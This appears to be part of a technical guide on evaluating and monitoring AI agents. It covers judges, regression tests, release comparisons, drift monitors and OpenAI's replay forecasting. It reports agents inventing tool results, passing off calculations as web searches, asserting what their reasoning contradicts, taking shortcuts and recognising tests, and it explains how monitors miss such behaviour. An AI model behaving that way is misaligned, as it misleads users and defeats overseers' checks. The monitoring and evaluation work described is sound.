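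Sometimes the score was correct but omitted the most important part of the run. An agent that declines to answer and one that leaks a customer's credit card number while failing the task both score zero. In the airline tasks, some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card.

The team checked Docent's flags by reading a sample of the flagged runs. This shows how often the flags were right, but not how many cases the tool missed, so the real number of shortcuts could be higher. Still, a few confirmed cases are enough reason to recheck a score.

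### When a trace misleads its reader

The reasoning that many models write out before they act may not explain what the agent did, though reviewers naturally read it that way. In a trace from TRAIL, the agent wrote that it would call its search agent, but its code only printed the request. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* attributes 13.2% of its agent's failures to such contradictions between reasoning and action.

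A reader can see when the recorded reasoning contradicts the action, but reasoning that fits the action and played no part in causing it is harder to detect. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) examines this problem. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its new model GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor.

Pandey describes a similar problem with explanations produced by a separate program. A risk-scoring system correctly flagged certain cases, but the program attributed the decisions to geography when the real cause was the person's behaviour. Engineers spent time on the wrong factor, and the company's audit records contained a false reason. The team discovered this by changing the geography, which barely altered the scores.

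The shop could test its agent's reasoning in the same way. If the agent writes that it chose order 1041 because it matched the customer's description, a tester can reverse the list of orders and rerun the request several times with payments disconnected. If the agent now chooses 1187, an order's position in the list probably mattered more than the description.

Reviewers can answer much of this objection by looking at actions and outside records before reading any reasoning. In the kettle case, the recorded messages and tool calls are enough to prove the mistake. Misleading reasoning does the most damage when someone wants to know why the agent acted as it did or whether it would do so again.

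The objection applies to judges too, because a judge may miss the same things as the agent. If both use the same model and it tends to pick the first item in a list, the judge may not flag order 1041. Dubois and colleagues note that judges sometimes favour output from their own model or similar ones, and can also prefer longer answers. They suggest using several models as judges and having people read the cases where the judges disagree.

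A second judge helps more when its mistakes differ from the first judge's. Suppose two judges each catch 80% of wrong refunds and clear 97% of good runs, and the shop reads only the runs that both flag. If their mistakes are independent, the shop reads about 15 runs a day instead of 308, and about six of those contain wrong refunds. It also misses about two more wrong refunds a day than it would with one judge. If the judges make exactly the same mistakes, the second one changes nothing. The shop can estimate how much their mistakes overlap by testing both judges on 100 known failures. If each judge misses 20 and their mistakes are independent, they should share about four misses, so 15 shared misses would suggest that they tend to miss the same failures.

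Adding more judges can't reveal a mistake that all of them make. Finding it requires people to regularly read a few random runs without seeing the judges' verdicts. Single steps can look right to these readers too, as in Pandey's mistaken-client case, so they need the whole run, the payment records and enough time to compare them.

### Turning failures into tests

After reviewers confirm a failure, they can turn its trace into a regression test, which shows whether a later version of the agent makes the same mistake. For the wrong refund, they would save the customer's message, the two orders and the refund policy, replace the personal details with invented ones, and disconnect the payment service. The agent passes if it refunds the cracked kettle or asks which one the customer means. Because runs vary, the agent has to attempt the test several times. Song recommends giving each rule in the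 contract a stable identifier, so the team can see which rule the agent broke when a test fails.

One such test is easy to pass for the wrong reason. The cracked kettle was the more recent purchase, so an agent that always refunds the latest order would pass. The reviewers should add a second version in which the older kettle is the damaged one, and a third in which the customer doesn't give enough detail to show which kettle they mean. The agent should pass the third version only if it asks the customer or hands the case to an employee.

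## How behaviour is compared with a baseline

Regression tests check for known mistakes, but they don't show whether the agent as a whole is good enough. That depends on what the shop compares it with. Suppose the agent fails in 4% of runs, as the shop's reviewers estimated, and refunds the wrong order in 0.1%. The baseline figures below are invented.

| Baseline | Question | Baseline figure | Result |
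|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version | Did the release make the agent worse? | 5% of runs failed | Pass |
| The agent's own recent past | Has something changed? | 4% failed last month | Pass |
| The same work done by staff | Is the agent worth using? | 2% of cases go wrong | Fail, on errors alone |
| Written standard | Is the agent acceptable? | At most one wrong refund in 5,000 runs | Fail, with five |

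A release can make an agent worse even though the agent still meets the written standard, for example by doubling wrong refunds from one in 20,000 runs to one in 10,000. The comparison with staff also involves more than errors. An agent that makes twice as many mistakes as staff may still be worth using if it answers at three in the morning and its mistakes are easy to fix.

An agent can change without a release, so comparing it with its own past is different from comparing it with the previous version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. A provider can point a model name at a newer model, and a team that tests only its own releases would not notice. Song recommends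 treating a forced change of model as a release and repeating the tests.

A written standard needs to limit both wrong actions and unnecessary refusals. An agent that hands every customer to an employee will never refund the wrong order, so Song's method also limits how often an agent may decline a case it could have handled. For safety rules, Song requires every test case to pass in each of three to five repeated runs. Even if an agent passes 20 cases in all five runs, its failure rate could still be about 3%, by the bound used earlier.

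### Comparing two versions

Suppose the shop grades runs from both versions and finds that the old one failed in 4% and the new one in 5%. To judge whether chance could explain the difference, statisticians divide it by its standard error:

$$z = \frac{p_2-p_1}{\sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two failure rates, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of runs, and $\bar p$ is the failure rate across all runs. If the versions were equally good, $z$ would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 5% of the time.

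| Runs of each version | $z$ | Plausible true difference |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.8 | From 1.6 points better to 3.6 points worse |
| 5,000 | 2.4 | From 0.2 to 1.8 points worse |

The new version is probably worse if the shop has 5,000 runs of each version, but with only 500 of each, the shop can't tell. The smaller test doesn't show that the versions are equally good, because its result is compatible with the new version failing almost twice as often as the old one.

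The shop can work out beforehand how many runs it needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two failure rates, the number for each version is about

$$n \approx 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

This gives about 6,700 runs of each version to tell 4% from 5%. The shop would need about 23,500 runs of each to detect a doubling in wrong refunds from 0.1% to 0.2%. Imperfect grading increases the number of runs needed. The judge described earlier catches 80% of failures and clears 97% of good runs, so using it would reduce the $z$ of 2.4 to about 1.6.

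Giving both versions the same requests can save a lot of runs, because requests that both versions handle equally well or badly drop out of the comparison. Song recommends McNemar's test, which uses only the requests where the two versions differ:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|a-b|-1)^2}{a+b}$$

Here $a$ is the number of requests that only the old version failed, and $b$ is the number that only the new version failed. Suppose that out of 1,000 requests the old version fails 40 and the new one fails 50, and that both fail the same 36. Then $a$ is 4, $b$ is 14, and the result is 4.5, above the usual cut-off of 3.84. Two separate samples of 1,000 with the same failure counts would give a $z$ of only 1.1. The more the failures overlap, the fewer requests a paired comparison needs. If runs vary so much that each version fails a different set of requests every time, pairing helps little.

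A better total can also hide a new and serious failure. Song illustrates this with an invented agent that approves product reviews for publication. An engineer edits the prompt so that the agent sends fewer angry but acceptable reviews to a person. The paper reports that the share of 200 test cases passing all five runs rises from 91% to 93.5%, although its case counts give 95.5%. But the edited agent publishes personal data in three of the 20 cases designed to test for it, while the old version did so in none. The edited version would pass a release rule based on the total, but it would fail one that set a separate limit for each kind of case.

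### When the mix of requests changes

The mix of requests affects the failure rate in production as it does in a demonstration. Suppose the agent fails on 2% of easy requests and 10% of hard ones. If a sale cuts the share of easy requests from 80% to 50%, the overall failure rate rises from 3.6% to 6%, even though the agent behaves as before.

Suppose a shop releases a new version of its agent during a sale, when the mix of requests may change. The shop can correct for this change by calculating a failure rate for each type of request and combining the rates in fixed proportions.

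| | Easy | Hard | Overall, as observed | Overall, at 80% easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, before the sale | 2% | 10% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Old version, during the sale | 2% | 10% | 6% | 3.6% |
| New version, during the sale | 1.5% | 8% | 4.75% | 2.8% |

Someone who compared the new version's 4.75% failure rate with the old version's 3.6% would probably withdraw the new version, even though it is the better agent. The observed rate is still the right one for planning how many failures staff will have to repair, because it reflects the requests that actually arrive.

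The shop has to define the types by the request, not by what the agent did. If it counted every run with more than five tool calls as hard, a new version that made unnecessary calls on easy requests would cause those requests to be counted as hard, and the correction would hide the problem. The correction also accounts only for differences that the shop has recorded. If customers during the sale are more likely to own two similar kettles and nobody records that, both types of request may become harder in a way the correction misses.

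Test sets can also have a mix of requests that doesn't match real traffic. Levit, Ledgard and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*, measured this mismatch for Microsoft's office software, where privacy rules keep engineers from reading most requests. A language model inside the protected system labels each request by features such as purpose, tone and desired output, and only the labels leave the system. The team compared a week of real traffic in April 2026 with test sets for an agent that creates Excel files. On a scale where 1 means an identical mix and 0 means no better than random shuffling, the old hand-picked test set scored 0.284, and a synthetic set built to follow the traffic scored 0.917.

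A judge model rated the agent's accuracy on a scale of 1 to 5, giving it 4.29 on the old, hand-picked tests and 3.71 on the new set. The old tests probably overstated the agent's accuracy. But a language model wrote the new requests, and they may have been harder for reasons unrelated to the mix of requests. The high score of 0.917 is also less impressive than it looks, because it compares label frequencies, which the generator copied.

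### Trying a new version on live requests

Developers have three common ways to compare a new version with the current one on today's requests instead of last month's.

In shadow running, the new version receives a copy of each live request while the old version still serves customers. The new version can look up orders, but the software records its refunds instead of issuing them. If the two versions propose different refunds in 1% of 10,000 daily runs, staff have 100 pairs to examine each day, and at least one refund in each pair is usually wrong. Shadow running can therefore reveal a new tendency to choose the wrong order, as well as crashes, delays and higher costs, without risk to customers.

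A shadow run, in which the new version processes live requests but only the old version's replies and actions take effect, can't show how customers would react to the new version. If the new version asks which kettle has the cracked lid, the customer never sees the question, and their next message responds to what the old version said. If the new version issues a refund, the refund is intercepted and never changes the database, so later steps are also unreliable. The shop also pays for two model runs per request.

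Gradual release, also called a canary release, sends a small share of customers to the new version and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. At 1% of the shop's traffic, the new version handles 100 runs a day. If it refunds the wrong order 5% of the time, there is a more than 99% chance of at least one wrong refund on the first day. If it does so 0.2% of the time, the chance is 18%, and the error is found only if someone notices it.

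Sending a small share of traffic to the new version limits damage but makes small differences hard to detect. At 5% of traffic, one day gives 500 runs of the new version and 9,500 of the old. Even if the shop grades all of them, failure rates of 5% and 4% give a $z$ of 1.1. The shop would need about eight days of runs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The choice of customers also affects the comparison, because companies often begin with their own employees, volunteers or customers in one country, whose requests may differ from everyone else's. A randomised comparison avoids this by assigning customers to versions at random over the same days. A sale or a payment outage then affects both groups alike, so any difference too large to be chance must come from the version. With an even split, the shop's traffic would supply the 6,700 runs of each version in less than a day and a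 half. Grading all 13,400 by hand at three minutes each would take 670 hours, so the shop would need automatic checks or a longer test with a sample.

The shop should assign each customer, rather than each run, to a version, so that someone who writes back tomorrow gets the same one. It should also decide in advance when to evaluate the result. If it tests every day for ten days and stops as soon as $|z|$ exceeds 1.96, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%. The shop should wait for the planned evaluation when differences are small, but switch the new version off immediately if it starts refunding the same order over and over.

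Randomisation doesn't completely stop the versions from affecting each other. If the new version overloads a shared payment service with repeated calls, refunds may fail for both groups, and the comparison will make the new version look harmless. Some failures also go unnoticed until long after the test, when a customer reads a bank statement or an accountant closes the quarter's books.

### Monitoring the failure rate over time

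After a release, the shop can plot the daily failure rate on a control chart, a method that factories have used since the 1920s. The chart has a centre line at the normal rate and limits three standard errors above and below it. If the shop grades 1,000 random runs a day and normally finds that 4% fail, the limits are

$$0.04 \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{0.04 \times 0.96}{1000}}$$

or about 2.1% and 5.9%. A steady agent would cross them by chance about once a year. With only 100 graded runs a day, the upper limit would be almost 10%.

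| New failure rate | Chance of an alarm each day | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 9 days |
| 6% | 57% | 2 days |
| 8% | Over 99% | 1 day |

A cumulative sum chart finds small changes sooner by adding up the excess over several days. With a common setting, the shop adds each day's excess above 4.3% to a running total that never falls below zero, and raises an alarm when the total passes 3.1 points. A rise to 5% would then trigger an alarm after about five days instead of nine, without more false alarms. Narrower limits on the ordinary chart would also shorten the wait, but would produce more false alarms. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this trade-off between false alarms and delay. It also lists places where a change can begin, including the requests, the model, the tools and the rules about what to refuse. An alarm does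 not identify which of these changed.

These limits work only if days differ by chance alone. If Monday's requests are harder than Friday's, the chart will raise too many alarms unless the shop corrects for the mix of requests. Switching to a new judge model can also shift the line suddenly, so the shop should first grade a few hundred old runs with both judges.

The hardest choice is which period to treat as normal. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) compares alarm limits fixed at the start with limits updated from recent data. In simulations, fixed limits raised alarms when agents were only learning about a changing environment. Moving limits avoided those alarms but also adjusted to slow deterioration. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off.

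Suppose the shop's failure rate climbs steadily from 4% to 6% over 200 days. The average of the previous 30 days is never more than about 0.16 points behind the current rate, so a chart that uses this average would raise hardly more alarms than if nothing had changed. Fixed limits would very probably reveal the rise before it was complete. The shop can use moving limits to detect sudden faults and fixed limits to detect slow decline.

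A faulty period can become the baseline if nobody reads the runs from it. Suppose the shop sets its limits in a week when a database error makes 8% of runs fail. The limits are then about 5.4% and 10.6%. While the error persists, the chart shows a stable process. When someone repairs the database, the failure rate returns to 4%, which is below the lower limit and triggers an alarm.

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes conditions that a baseline should meet before anyone uses it. It must cover the agent's whole range of tasks, including difficult and hostile requests, and its runs must not vary too much. For the riskiest agents, it needs at least 500 runs, and people must approve at least 10% of them. Reviewers who read 50 of the shop's runs would have a 98% chance of seeing, at least once, the fault that appears in 8% of runs.

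Updates to the baseline need the same care. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), a drift monitor that learns from users' corrections, tests both the old and the proposed reference examples before accepting a change. Song forbids any program that improves an agent from changing the criteria others use to judge it.

### Comparing patterns of tool calls

Grading 1,000 runs a day is expensive, so many monitors compare something that requires no grading, such as how often an agent uses each tool. Let $p_i$ be tool $i$'s share of all calls in the baseline period and $q_i$ its share now. The total variation distance is

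$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i-q_i|$$

It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two periods have no tool in common. Levit and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares both periods with their midpoint, $m_i = (p_i+q_i)/2$:

$$\text{JS} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2\ln 2}\sum_i\left(p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{m_i}+q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}\right)}$$

It also ranges from 0 to 1, and they chose it because it is highly sensitive to categories that are common in one set and absent from the other.

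Here are two possible changes to the refund agent. In one, a programmer adds the refund policy to the order look-up result, so the agent no longer needs to request it. In the other, the agent starts refunding the wrong order ten times as often.

| Per 1,000 runs | Baseline | Policy included in look-up | More wrong refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order look-ups | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Policy requests | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
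| Refunds | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Of these, wrong refunds | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Total variation distance | – | 0.38 | 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | – | 0.48 | 0 |

The harmless improvement produces a large drift, while the harmful change produces none. If the shop also counted pairs of successive calls, it could notice an agent that starts to issue refunds before it reads the policy, but no count of tool names will reveal a wrong order number. Drift measures are best used to decide which runs to read, and measuring the failure rate still requires grading. Naveed and colleagues warn that detecting drift does not establish its cause or consequences. In the 94 sources they reviewed, changes in a system's inputs were among the most frequently monitored properties. Only two sources monitored whether the right answer for a given input had changed, as it does when the shop shortens its refund period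 from 30 days to 14.

Two samples from an unchanged agent never match exactly, so any measured distance also has to be compared with the distance between two normal samples, called the noise floor. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) measured a noise floor of 0.033 for a group of models that answer questions together. When one model turned bad for a tenth of the period under comparison, the distance was 0.036, barely above the noise floor. It rose to 0.074 when the model was bad for a fifth of the period. A weekly comparison can therefore miss a fault that begins on the last evening of the week.

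The formula can also miss changes. Pandey simulated five weeks in which a system's outputs narrowed from 20 categories to three while accuracy stayed between 86% and 88%. He presents this as a change that accuracy misses, but he set the accuracy figures himself, so the simulation can't show how often this happens. One of his drift measures, entropy, describes how evenly the outputs are spread. In the fourth week the system used only eight categories, yet entropy was 0.973, slightly higher than the 0.965 of the healthy first week. This is probably because the formula scales entropy by the number of categories still in use, so eight evenly used categories score the same as 20. Pandey also tracked a plain count of categories, which showed the narrowing clearly.

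### A drift monitor that separated every case

Narayanan and Nagaraj designed their monitor for banks. They argue that output statistics are not enough, because an agent could go on approving 73% of credit applications while it approves them for different and easily exploited reasons. Their monitor therefore tracks the reasoning that an agent writes before it acts. A separate model turns each piece of reasoning into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar texts get similar lists. The monitor averages the embeddings of the approved baseline runs and those of the latest 100 production runs, and calculates

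$$D = 1-\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two averages.

To set the threshold, the monitor repeatedly draws two random samples from the baseline runs and records the distance between them. For the riskiest agents, the threshold is the 95th percentile of these distances. An agent gets a human review if the distance between its new runs and the baseline is above the threshold, and is taken out of service if that distance is more than 1.5 times the threshold.

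When a drift threshold is set by comparing two samples of baseline runs, the samples must be the same sizes as those the monitor compares in use. Narayanan and Nagaraj show the effect of splitting 500 baseline runs into halves of 250 instead. The variance of the difference between the halves' averages is proportional to $\frac{1}{250}+\frac{1}{250}$, or 0.008, but in use the monitor compares 500 runs with 100, which gives 0.012. The threshold is therefore too low, and the monitor flagged about 90% of the riskiest agents although nothing about them had changed. Sample sizes must match for any drift measure, including counts of tool calls.

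With the corrected threshold, the monitor classified all 17 simulated agents correctly. Ten agents did not change, and their distances were 0.6 to 0.9 times the threshold. The other seven received an artificial shift of 0.60 at right angles to their original direction, and their distances were 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold.

No language model ran in this test. The embeddings were random numbers scattered around a direction for each agent, and the shift was large. The result confirms that the calculation works when its assumptions hold, but it doesn't show that real reasoning behaves like the random numbers. None of the ten unchanged agents was flagged, but this is weak evidence too. The design allows false flags in 1%, 5% or 10% of checks, depending on an agent's risk level. If it worked exactly as intended, a single trial would have about a 55% chance of producing no false flags for these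 ten agents, so another trial could easily include one.

Small or partial changes are harder to detect because, for small angles, $D$ grows with the square of the shift. If only one run in ten changed, the average would move about a tenth as far and $D$ would grow by about a hundredth as much. For the agent at 8.3 times its threshold, that increase would be less than a tenth of the threshold, and the monitor would often miss it. Wrong refunds affect one run in 1,000. Even if the agent made that mistake in every run, its reasoning might read almost the same apart from the order number.

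The simulation also drew every run independently. Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that real traffic may come in clusters, change slowly or contain more extreme cases than the baseline, which could cause more false alarms than planned. Because written reasoning can mislead, they treat a large shift as a reason for review rather than proof of a fault.

### Tests on changes that nobody planted

The evidence for other drift monitors is similar. *Nautilus Compass* is presented as a monitor for production agents, but its alarm thresholds were set using 100 synthetic prompts. *Agent Drift* (2026) reports that, across 847 simulated workflows, drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions and 53.2% of financial analysis systems had drifted by 500 interactions. These figures reflect the simulation's assumptions and should not be quoted as rates for deployed agents.

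Existing tests on natural change examine the parts around an agent, not its behaviour on real tasks. The earliest concern models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* summarises a comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which found large differences on several tasks. The same study also repeated the same questions on one version, and the answers differed 2.8% or 7.0% of the time. This second measurement is needed to tell how much of the difference between versions was ordinary variation.

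The largest test, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), checked 189 live model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Each check requested a single token and recorded the probabilities the model gave to candidate tokens, which can reveal a small change in the model before any answer looks different. To avoid false alarms, the method reported a change only when its statistic rose at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average. The researchers had no record of when the models really changed, so they asked some providers to confirm suspected changes but could not count how many changes the method missed. A change in a token's probability also does not show that an agent built on the model would act differently.

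Tools change as well. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) collected 107 real changes in software packages and documentation that agents' stored instructions rely on, none of them generated by a language model. This is a more realistic test than renaming fields by hand. The test measures whether a monitor detects outdated instructions, which is useful for maintenance, but an agent may recover from an outdated instruction or never use it.

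A direct test would follow a deployed agent while its model, tools and customers change as they normally do, and would grade its runs independently of the monitor. The shop could try this on a small scale by recording the date of every known change and grading 1,000 random runs a day for six months. It could then count how many real increases in failures the drift monitor flagged, how long each took to detect, and how many false alarms there were. Six months might contain only five harmful changes, and even if the monitor caught all five, the shop could not rule out that it misses 45% of such changes.

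## Replaying production traffic before a release

Replay lets developers look for failures in a new version of an agent before anyone uses it. A drift monitor can raise an alarm only after the agent has dealt with real customers, and even a gradual release exposes some of them to a faulty version. To replay traffic, developers take recorded conversations from the current version, give a new model the same context and examine what it does next. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this method at OpenAI on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI calls the method Deployment Simulation. Most of the study concerns chat, but one part covers coding agents.

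### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. It picks user messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations and cuts each conversation off after the chosen message. GPT-5.4 then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the team's list, and the team adds any important ones. The team then finalises the grading instructions, and a judge model labels every reply. If 20 of 200,000 replies contain harassment, the forecast is 10 per 100,000. After the release, the same judge labels real GPT-5.4 replies, and the team compares the observed rate with the forecast.

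The study tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task without doing it. Williams and colleagues measure the error of a forecast as a factor:

$$\text{error factor} = \max\left(\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{observed}},\ \frac{\text{observed}}{\text{forecast}}\right)$$

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error factor of 1.5 for its forecasts. If the forecast is 10 failures per 100,000 runs, an error of that size means the observed rate is either 15 or about 6.7. At the shop's 10,000 runs a day, the forecast would be one failure every 24 hours, and the actual rate would be one every 16 or 36 hours. Half of the forecasts had larger errors, and OpenAI says the worst were roughly ten times larger.

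These errors don't include the judge's own mistakes. If the judge misses half of all harassment both before and after the release, a forecast can match the observed rate exactly and still be half the true rate.

### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

The team registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the release, so that it could not adjust them to fit the results. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. GPT-5.4 was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the results until the next day. The published forecasts are the April ones. The team also applied the method retrospectively to earlier releases, using GPT-5 conversations to forecast GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.1 conversations to forecast GPT-5.2.

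Here are five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Stating as true what its reasoning says is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
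| Presenting a calculation as a web search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

In the first row, misstated tool results more than tripled, and the replay predicted the new rate to within about 4%. A shop would want to know this before switching models, because an agent that invents tool results could confirm a refund it never issued. In the last two rows, the replay predicted a large fall, but the rate rose.

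In the study's best-known result, replay correctly predicted whether the rate of some kind of disallowed content would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%). These were all the cases across the three releases in which the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's existing tests, built from real conversations that had made earlier models misbehave, got seven right (54%). When Williams and colleagues included the other behaviours, which had no such tests, replay got the direction right for 84% of the large changes.

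The gap between 92% and 54% is partly due to how the team scored ties. On extremist content, the older tests found no failures in any model and so predicted no change, which accounted for three of their six misses. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the older tests did slightly better, with nine right against eight for replay. For GPT-5.4, the only release where the team made forecasts without knowing the results, each method got seven of nine directions right. Replay did better on the large changes, which matter most, but this finding is based on a small number of cases.

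The evaluation also compared replay with a baseline forecast that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Replay was closer to the observed rate for 11 of the 20 behaviours. Based on the published rates, the median error factor was about 1.5 for both methods, and the registered statistical test did not show that replay was more accurate. Replay did better for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. Developers can't use this pattern to decide when to trust replay, because they don't know before the release which rates will change a lot.

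Replay did better than rates estimated from the older tests on six of nine kinds of content ($p = 0.047$). But the team found and corrected a mistake in those estimates after seeing the results, so it does not present this as confirmation. The original March forecasts did not significantly beat either alternative.

### A new failure, and why its forecast was wrong

The audit is supposed to find misbehaviour that nobody thought to test for. One new kind appeared during the study, when GPT-5.1 began using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues call this calculator hacking. They established only after the release that their audit of replayed conversations would have caught it beforehand. They call this limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity, because the behaviour was relatively common.

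The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new misbehaviour. In about 700,000 conversations, a behaviour that occurs in 0.003% of replies should appear about 20 times. The team assumed that its audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times. If that assumption is right, the team can be fairly confident that no new misbehaviour occurred in more than 0.003% of replies.

Calculator hacking also produced the worst forecast for GPT-5.4, with an error factor of 21. To find out why, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. If the simulation were perfect, this would reproduce the observed rate, apart from chance. The total error can then be split into two parts:

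$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{observed}} = \frac{r_{\text{own}}}{\text{observed}} \times \frac{\text{forecast}}{r_{\text{own}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{own}}$ is the rate when GPT-5.4 answers its own past conversations. The first fraction measures how much the simulation differs from the real service, and the second measures the effect of using GPT-5.2's conversations instead. The two can cancel, so if the simulation halves a rate and the older conversations double it, the forecast will look perfect.

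Most of the large errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from the simulation. Without the simulation's errors, the largest error factor would have been about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was that it generated the replies with different software than it uses to serve ChatGPT, and says it has since fixed this.

The rate of a typical behaviour also varied more from week to week within one release than it changed from one release to the next. That suggests replaying only the most recent conversations, although OpenAI's edits to the models' standing instructions during those weeks could explain some of the variation.

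OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety document published with the model in July, describes how the company now uses the method. It replays the same kind of traffic through both the old and the new model and compares the two simulated rates, so that errors common to both should largely cancel. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations, the median error factor was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for other misbehaviour. But it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. A company that wants to check its forecasts should keep the old set-up running until it has done so.

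### Models that recognise a test

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises that it is being tested. This can make the results misleading, because the model may behave better in tests than in use. OpenAI notes in its research that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of some tests of models' behaviour.

Many tests are easy to recognise, for example because they read like exam questions or ask for a file called `solution.py`. A replayed conversation has fewer of these clues because its messages come from a real user who had a purpose in writing them.

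Williams and colleagues measured the difference with GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each conversation and classified it as real use or a test. One monitor searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). A second monitor looked for any reasoning about how somebody might grade or supervise the model.

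| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

Replay is close to real use on the first measure and slightly lower on the other two. The tests are far from both. The model mistook 5% of real conversations for tests, and these often did resemble tests, since many came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

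The comparison used GPT-5.2 on its own past conversations, which is the easiest case. A new model sees replies that another model wrote, and might take them as a clue that the conversation is a replay. The system card for GPT-5.6 reports very little reasoning about grading when OpenAI replayed ChatGPT and coding traffic through GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family. This is somewhat reassuring, but the monitors can find only what a model writes down, so they would miss a model that recognised a replay without mentioning it.

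### Simulating the tools

Replay is harder for agents because they act between the user's message and the final reply. If a new coding model runs its commands on live systems during the test, it might delete files or leak data, the kind of harm the test is meant to prevent. Disconnecting the tools doesn't work either, since the model needs their results to continue.

The recorded results are enough only while the new model makes the same calls as the old one. In the kettle case, the shop could give a new model the recorded run up to the point where the look-up returned two orders, then see what it does next. If the model requested a refund, the software would intercept the request, as in shadow running, and the shop could see whether the new model makes the old mistake. But if the model tried to retrieve a photograph of the lid from the customer's earlier messages, which the old model never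 did, the software would have no recorded result to return.

Williams and colleagues fill such gaps with a tool simulator, a second language model that writes the result a tool would probably have returned. They tested it on about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had used the coding agent Codex. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, GPT-5.5 repeated the final turn, which could include many tool calls, and another copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. The simulator had four aids:

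- The original run. If the new model makes an identical call, the simulator can return the recorded result, including a timeout or another temporary failure.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated environment. The simulator can run commands there and return real output when they need no network access or other outside systems.
- A searchable database of tool calls and results from other conversations, which shows what a given tool's output usually looks like.
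- Read-only access to network services, so that the simulator can look something up but not change it.

To test how realistic the result was, the team showed a discriminator, also built on GPT-5.4, the real and simulated endings of a run in random order and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, almost the 50% expected from guessing. Different models produced the two endings, which should have made the discriminator's task easier, because differences in the models' typical behavior could also have revealed which ending was simulated.

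This result doesn't prove that the simulated tool results were correct. The same model served as simulator and discriminator, and it may fail to notice its own typical mistakes. The team also improved the two alternately over eight rounds, so the score applies to that pair. In a similar test for the GPT-5.6 system card, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the discriminator, mistook the simulated run for the real one 42% of the time. A realistic simulated result can also mislead the agent. If the simulator wrongly reports that a warranty has expired, a refund agent may refuse a valid claim, and the shop would count a failure that the simulator caused.

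A more direct check is to compare the simulated and real rates of misbehaviour. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's coding runs through GPT-5.4 itself, the rates roughly matched, with differences that OpenAI describes as just about within the margin of error. In the same simulation, GPT-5.5 misbehaved more often than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

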